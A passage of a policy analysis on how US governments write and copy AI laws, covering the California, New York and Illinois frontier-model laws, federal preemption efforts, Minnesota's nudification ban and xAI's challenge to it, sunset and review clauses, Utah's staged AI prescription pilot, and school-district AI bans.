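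California and New York require large developers to send them regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models the developers use internally. Phillips-Robins and Singer say it isn't clear what the states are supposed to do with these reports. If Oregon has nobody who can assess them, it should leave this duty out, because it would otherwise have to protect highly sensitive documents that it never uses. Leaving the duty out adds no new requirement for companies, so it does little harm to uniformity.

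**References to other laws.** SB 53 relies on other parts of California's legal code, including a general whistleblower law and a state hotline. Illinois replaced these with its own Whistleblower Act and its attorney general's hotline. Other references are easier to miss:

- Illinois's February bill allowed companies to follow an equivalent federal reporting rule even if that rule didn't require reports to "the State of California". The final law has "Illinois".
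- New York's amending bill keeps companies' internal-use reports out of public records, but it cites the section where California's layout would put them. New York had moved that duty to another section.
- Illinois's final law exempts employees' reports under "Section 30" from its public records law. Those reports are in Section 20, and Section 30 is about something else.

A court would probably work out what the legislators meant, but an employee who reports her employer's safety failures shouldn't have to rely on that. Drafters can catch most of these mistakes by checking what every section number, agency name and state name in the bill refers to.

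References to a state's own laws can cause trouble later. Illinois's frontier law takes its definition of artificial intelligence from a law on digital copies of people's voices and likenesses. If legislators amend that definition to deal with voice cloning, they may accidentally change the frontier law.

**Later amendments.** The three laws may soon diverge. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the main definitions. New York's new office can write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature. It must also suggest updates from 2028, and Illinois's agency must do the same from 2029.

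Oregon could adopt California's text as it stands today and ignore later changes, but its definitions might then end up different from other states'. It could instead adopt California's definitions along with any future changes to them. That would let California's legislature change Oregon's law without consulting anyone in Oregon, and it may also violate Oregon's constitution. A safer clause would give an Oregon agency 90 days after each change in California to recommend whether to follow it, and leave the decision to Oregon's legislators. The drafters should also publish their reason for each departure from the copied text, so that the next state can tell deliberate changes from mistakes.

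### Whether three states can set a national standard

Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, argues that the three laws may well shape policy for the whole country. He expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as global companies did with the European Union's privacy law. Pritzker seems to want something like this, since the Daily Herald describes his signing of the Illinois law as part of a push for a state-led national framework.

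Some of this spread is close to inevitable, because a company that publishes its framework on its website for Californians also publishes it for people in Wyoming. A company can also meet several states' duties by following the strictest one. If it reports an incident to all three states within 72 hours, it has also met California's 15-day deadline. This wouldn't work if one state required companies to publish what another told them to keep secret.

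Companies don't always extend strict rules to everyone, though. In 2018, shortly before the European privacy law took effect, Facebook changed its terms so that about 1.5 billion users outside Europe would no longer have a contract with its Irish subsidiary, which put them beyond the law's reach. Facebook could set different terms for different countries, but a frontier developer can hardly keep a separate safety framework for each state. The frontier laws were also fairly easy for companies to accept. CSIS found that the heaviest state proposals failed, while modest ones that matched what companies already did became law.

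The main objection is that about four-fifths of Americans live outside the three states and had no vote on these laws, yet they get the mistakes along with the benefits. If the clause on stolen weights is a mistake, it is now a mistake in all three states. Their agreement on it is no reassurance, because New York and Illinois took the wording from California. The computing threshold is even older. CSIS traces such thresholds in state bills to President Biden's 2023 executive order. SB 53 acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

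Other states can also make the common standard stricter more easily than they can relax it. Illinois has in effect imposed audits on the whole country's frontier developers. Even if Texas legislators think audits waste money, they can't exempt a company that also operates in Illinois.

In *America needs a consistent national approach to AI regulation*, Dearie argues that "uncoordinated" state laws create complexity and confusion, and calls for a single federal approach. His organisation's corporate advisers include Meta and Amazon, which have an interest in the outcome. The frontier laws are a poor example of this problem, because the three states coordinated their wording. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that developers weren't yet facing the large extra burden that supporters of federal preemption had predicted. But a federal law would at least give every state's voters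 a say, and a draft in Congress already builds on the three state laws.

The three laws probably amount to a national standard for published documents. But without its own law, Oregon has no automatic right to confidential incident reports and can't sue a company under the other states' laws. Copying the law would give Oregon a right to the reports and the power to sue. If Oregon mainly wants the information, it could first ask New York, whose new office may share incident reports with "other governmental entities" at its discretion.

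## Acting first within legal limits

Oregon can borrow from three frontier-model laws, but other governments have no leader to copy, or have one whose results will come too late. They must decide whether to write the first rule themselves.

### When it makes sense to go first

The case for acting first is strongest when a harm is already happening and nobody can undo it later. If strangers have copied a fake pornographic video of a pupil, a law passed two years from now won't erase the copies.

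The decision to act first also depends on whether any other government faces the same problem. Suppose Nevada wants rules on the AI that casinos use to decide which gamblers get free drinks. It would learn nothing from watching Vermont, which has no casinos.

A government should look first at the powers it already uses, such as those over purchasing, schools, police and professional licences. For example, a city can order its police not to arrest anyone on the basis of a face-recognition match alone. It doesn't need to define "developer" or use inspectors to do this, and companies in other states have few grounds to sue.

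Finally, an early rule should be easy to reverse. A school that switches off a chatbot can switch it back on next term, but auditors will oppose the repeal of a rule that requires audits.

A government doesn't need to meet all four conditions to act first. Severe and permanent harm can justify a rule that is hard to reverse. But if the government lacks the legal power to act, a court may block the rule before it protects anybody.

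### Four legal limits on American governments

Congress can preempt state law, either expressly or by passing a law that conflicts with it. A federal agency can generally do so only if Congress has given it that authority (Bullock, 2025, *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*).

The dormant Commerce Clause is a rule that courts infer from Congress's power over trade between the states. It mainly stops a state from favouring its own businesses. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from pigs kept in cramped pens, although nearly all the pigs lived elsewhere. Opponents of state AI laws prefer a 1970 case, in which the Court struck down an Arizona order requiring a grower to pack its cantaloupes there. Under that case, a law's burden on interstate trade must not be "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

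The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argues that laws like New York's RAISE Act fail this test because they are unlikely to make people much safer. Bullock doubts that judges will overrule a legislature on this. Drafters should still treat local and out-of-state companies alike. A government has more freedom when it is only choosing what to buy, because courts then treat it as a customer rather than a regulator.

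Laws on AI can raise First Amendment problems because AI systems produce text and images. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the state usually has to show that the law serves a compelling interest and that nothing less restrictive would work. Courts apply an easier test to laws aimed at something else, such as how a product functions. Disclosure rules can also raise First Amendment problems, because they force companies to speak. California's law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data has survived so far. In March 2026 a judge refused to block it because xAI hadn't shown that it was likely to win its challenge, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026).

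Cities must also check what their state allows. California's SB 53 blocks new local rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, and Texas's 2025 AI law overrides local rules on the use of AI systems. A state can also override a city after the city has acted, even on how the city runs its own departments.

### Federal preemption in December 2026

Congress has not passed a law that broadly preempts state AI rules. The main attempt to restrain the states is still President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It directs the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list "onerous" ones. It also calls for the Federal Communications Commission and the Federal Trade Commission to look for ways to override state laws.

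The order can't cancel any state law, because a president can only tell federal officials what to do. The Justice Department set up the task force on 9 January, according to Baker Botts' *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape* (2026). The department joined xAI's suit against Colorado in April, but Colorado replaced its law before any court ruled on it.

The threat to withhold money may have more effect. Under the order, states with onerous AI laws would lose federal broadband money that isn't for building networks, which totals more than $22 billion nationwide. In April some Missouri legislators hesitated over an AI bill because they feared losing $900 million, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Missouri Lawmakers Fear AI Bill Could Jeopardize Non-Deployment Funds* (2026). The Commerce Department hadn't yet explained how states could use this money, and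 members of Congress were still asking for that guidance in a letter of 11 June (Office of Rep. McClain Delaney, 2026).

It is unclear whether withholding the money would be legal. In November 2025 a federal court in Rhode Island struck down a similar attempt to make transport grants depend on help with immigration enforcement. But Bullock points out that the broadband law makes officials' decisions unusually hard to challenge, and that a state could wait years for its money even if it eventually won. California can take that risk more easily than a small rural state can.

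In July the FTC also asked for comments on a draft policy statement that federal law implicitly preempts laws like Colorado's 2024 act where the two conflict. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A policy statement can't normally preempt state law by itself, but a company could cite it in court.

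Only Congress could settle the matter, and its proposals have been getting narrower. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that, for three years, would have preempted state laws on developing AI models but not on using them. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would have moved the frontier AI rules of California, New York and Illinois to the federal level and still let state attorneys general enforce them.

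Their later bill, the FRONTIER Act, would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would not affect general laws, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors, or states' own purchasing. On 19 November Trahan went further and called for "floor preemption", under which states could keep any law more protective than the federal one. Senate negotiators have discussed a bill that would override state laws and let the federal government block unsafe models. They had published no text by mid-September (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*).

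In November's midterm elections, Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January. *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) predicts that the patchwork of state laws will survive, though a federal standard could follow. Trump can still veto bills, so any new law will probably need support from both parties. Broad preemption of state laws is therefore unlikely in the next two years, but a drafter should still prepare for a narrow version. Duties on frontier developers are the most exposed to preemption. Both the FRONTIER Act and the executive order's plan for legislation would leave rules on schools, purchasing and children's safety in place.

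### One national rule or fifty state rules

The best argument for a national rule is that AI products are used across state borders, while each state legislature has authority only within its own state. The executive order warns that 50 different regimes would be especially hard on start-ups, and it objects to states regulating beyond their borders. A federal agency could also employ specialists to test models before release, which a small state such as Wyoming would struggle to do. Supporters add that the United States is in a race with China, but that is an argument for light rules rather than national ones, because a heavy national rule could slow companies down more than several light state rules.

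The best argument for state action is that Congress often fails to act. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman who runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the June draft would turn the current floor on state legislation "into a federal ceiling". States would then have to wait for Congress to address any new kind of harm. State laws also make it possible to compare states that have a rule with states that don't. A national rule removes that comparison, and any mistake in it affects everybody at once. But comparison only helps if somebody measures the results, and states have rarely done so for AI.

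Floor preemption is an attractive compromise, but it would let states test only rules stricter than the federal one, so nobody would find out whether the federal minimum was too strict. It can also be hard to say which law is more protective. Suppose federal law required incident reports within 72 hours and a state gave companies 15 days but also required yearly audits. A court might have to decide whether to compare the laws clause by clause or as a whole.

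It would be reasonable to leave the testing of frontier models mainly to the federal government, once it has an adequate law, and to leave schools, policing and professional licences to the states. It is harder to say who should regulate a product that is sold nationwide but harms people one at a time.

### Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools

In May 2026 Minnesota became the first state to ban tools that turn ordinary photos of real people into realistic nude images. States had mostly punished the people who made or shared such images, though Texas and California had begun to target companies too, according to MultiState's *Minnesota Bans Nudification Technology in First-of-Its-Kind Law*.

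The harm was already happening and was hard to undo. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes a February hearing at which three women testified that a man they trusted had made sexual images of them. He had used a family photo from one woman's private Facebook account, and had done the same to more than 80 others. The bill's author, Representative Jessica Hanson, told colleagues that "we can't really afford to wait any longer". Only one of the 198 voting legislators opposed the bill.

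The Minnesota Legislature's *Chapter 72--H.F.No. 1606* bars anyone who controls a website, app or program from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. It exempts tools that require real technical skill from the user. People shown in the images can sue, and the attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful use. According to the Minnesota House Research Department, $500,000 was the minimum in an earlier version of the bill.

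xAI, whose chatbot Grok can edit images, sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect. It argued that the law restricts speech because of its content and makes no exception for parody, art or people who consent. A company can also be liable without knowing what its users did. If users made 100,000 such images, the maximum penalty would be $50 billion, xAI calculated in a complaint quoted in TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. The state replied that it was regulating what a tool can do, not what anyone expresses, and that xAI's own policies already forbid nudifying real people.

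xAI also warned that the law might cover pictures of people in swimwear. That isn't as far-fetched as it sounds. The ban borrows its definition of "intimate part" from Minnesota's law on sexual assault, where the term includes the buttocks and inner thigh. Legislators wrote that definition to deal with unwanted touching, for which a broad list makes sense. A state that copies the ban should write its own definition and decide explicitly what to do about consent.

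On 18 August, the Justice Department filed a statement arguing that Minnesota had gone further than federal law and that heavy state rules could slow the industry. The department took no position on whether the judge should block Minnesota's law (Constantin, 2026, *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota's nudify ban*). The filing may have surprised legislators, because the White House had said it wouldn't target state laws that protect children (ABC News, 2026, *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*). But as Bullock had pointed out, the executive order exempts child-safety laws only from its plan for legislation, not from lawsuits.

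Judge Donovan Frank refused xAI a temporary order on 31 July and a preliminary injunction on 4 September. He found that xAI had sued too late to claim an emergency and hadn't shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. He wrote that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State", as quoted in the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). He didn't consider whether xAI was likely to win its First Amendment claim, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*.

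xAI appealed the same day to the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region. In February that court had refused to block Minnesota's ban on political deepfakes because the challenger waited 16 months, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI waited less than three months, so the precedent only partly fits. Even if Minnesota wins the appeal, other states may learn only that xAI sued too late, and a state that wants to know whether such a ban is constitutional could wait much longer.

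*Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* (Ticong, 2026) reports that xAI says it disabled nudification for users in Minnesota and moderated over 10% more of their image-editing prompts. Researchers could therefore compare Minnesota with Wisconsin, which they couldn't do if xAI had changed Grok nationwide. But Minnesota's law doesn't require anyone to collect data, and it has no expiry date or scheduled review.

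### Clauses that make an early rule easier to correct

The data collection clause is the most useful of these because the others depend on it. Minnesota could have required each company to report how many requests it blocked, how many complaints it received from people shown in images, and how quickly it dealt with those complaints. The first report should cover the months before the rule takes effect, as a baseline.

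A review clause should name the evaluator, set aside money for the evaluation and require a public hearing on the result. Otherwise the review may be just a short memo that nobody reads.

Some numbers in a law will need to change before the legislature meets again. The computing threshold in the frontier laws is one example, since developers may find ways to build dangerous models with less computing power. Legislators can let an agency move such a number within a stated range, after public notice, while keeping the main duties in the statute. The range stops the agency from extending the law to every small company.

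A rule's expiry date has to allow time to collect and analyze evidence. Suppose a state enacts a rule in May 2027 and the duties start in January 2028. The first full year of data would run to December 2028, and the analysis might take until autumn 2029. Legislators could use it in their 2030 session, so the rule should expire in the middle of that year. If it expired in 2029, they would have to vote on renewal before they had any results.

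Expiry also changes what happens if the legislature does nothing. The hiring rule in the worked example has a 60% chance of bringing in $10 million a year and a 40% chance of costing $14 million a year. Suppose that after two years the evidence shows which of these is true, the rule has three useful years left, and there is a 30% chance that legislators will vote on it.

Without an expiry date, a bad rule survives if legislators don't vote, and the expected loss is 0.4 × 0.7 × $42 million, or about $12 million. With an expiry date, a good rule disappears if they don't vote, and the expected loss is 0.6 × 0.7 × $30 million, or about $13 million. The expiry date therefore helps only if it makes legislators more likely to vote. If it raises the chance of a vote from 30% to 80%, the expected loss falls to $3.6 million.

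### Whether expiry and review lead to revision

Experience in other fields suggests that expiry dates force votes, but that legislators mostly renew existing laws unless they learn something new. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005. After short extensions, it made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two. In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed that the government had used one of those two to collect records of millions of Americans' phone calls. When that power came up for renewal in 2015, Congress ended the bulk collection.

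In 1994 the US Congress banned assault weapons for ten years and ordered a study of the ban's effects. In 2004 a team led by the criminologist Christopher Koper concluded that it was still too early for a firm verdict on gun crime, partly because the ban exempted the many weapons and large magazines that people already owned, which delayed its effects. Congress let the ban expire that September, when ten years and a mandatory study had not been enough to establish how it affected gun crime.

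Reviews also take time and money. In 1976 Colorado passed the first general "sunset" law, which closed agencies automatically unless legislators renewed them after a review. About 36 states had such laws within five years. The political scientist Richard Kearney found that about a dozen had repealed or suspended them by 1990, and that the time and money spent on reviews were among the main reasons. A legislature with few staff should therefore save expiry dates for a handful of important rules.

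None of this evidence comes from AI laws. Colorado's AI law had no expiry date, but its approaching start date put similar pressure on legislators, and they rewrote it.

### Utah's staged permission for AI prescriptions

A government can also act first by allowing a new use of AI, and it can do so in stages. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, October 2026) describes how the doctors' role shrinks as the number of patients grows. The last column of the table is a calculation of what each stage could reveal.

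| Patients | What the physician does | If the stage ends with no serious errors so far, the true rate is probably below |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews decisions afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

If the system made a serious error with 3% of patients, the chance of seeing no such errors in the first 100 would be 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 5%. The early stages are therefore good at catching common errors, but an error that affects one patient in 1,000 has about a 61% chance of not appearing among the first 500.

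That is probably acceptable for acne, because the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, but it would not be acceptable for heart drugs. A state that copies the design for riskier medicines should require many more patients at each stage and let the company advance only if the error rate is low enough.

The pilot meets most of the conditions for going first. Utah already licenses people who prescribe drugs, it can end the pilot, and doctors can usually see within weeks or months whether an acne treatment is working. Waiting would do fairly mild harm, but so would a mistake.

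### What New York City and Los Angeles could learn from each other

The two largest American school districts both restricted students' use of generative AI in September 2026. New York City banned it in elementary and middle schools, and Los Angeles announced a moratorium for all students (*AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything. Can School Districts Really Ban It?*, Education Week, September 2026). Both districts used authority they already had over their classrooms, and both can lift the restrictions fairly easily.

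They acted with little evidence. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Education Week, November 2026) reports that a Stanford review of 1,686 papers on AI in education found only 52 studies that could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, but neither use helped consistently. A ban on all student use also stops the more promising uses.

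The useful difference between the two districts is in their rules for high schools. Los Angeles could learn from New York whether teenagers who may use AI at school write better or worse without it, and how much extra cheating teachers have to deal with. New York could learn from Los Angeles whether a ban in high schools reduces students' use of AI or just moves it to their phones and homes. The districts will learn less from comparing younger students, because both restrict AI for that age group.

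The two cities' districts could agree now to give the same short writing test and the same anonymous survey each spring. They could then compare how much the results change in each city, since simply comparing test scores would be misleading when the cities differ in many other ways. New York can also compare its eighth-graders with its ninth-graders, who are a year apart in age but under different rules.

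When Los Angeles decides to end the moratorium, an even better option would be to let AI back into 40 high schools chosen by lottery and keep it out of the rest for a year. If the city picked volunteers instead, it would probably get the schools with the most enthusiastic teachers, and the results would look too good, as in China's policy trials.
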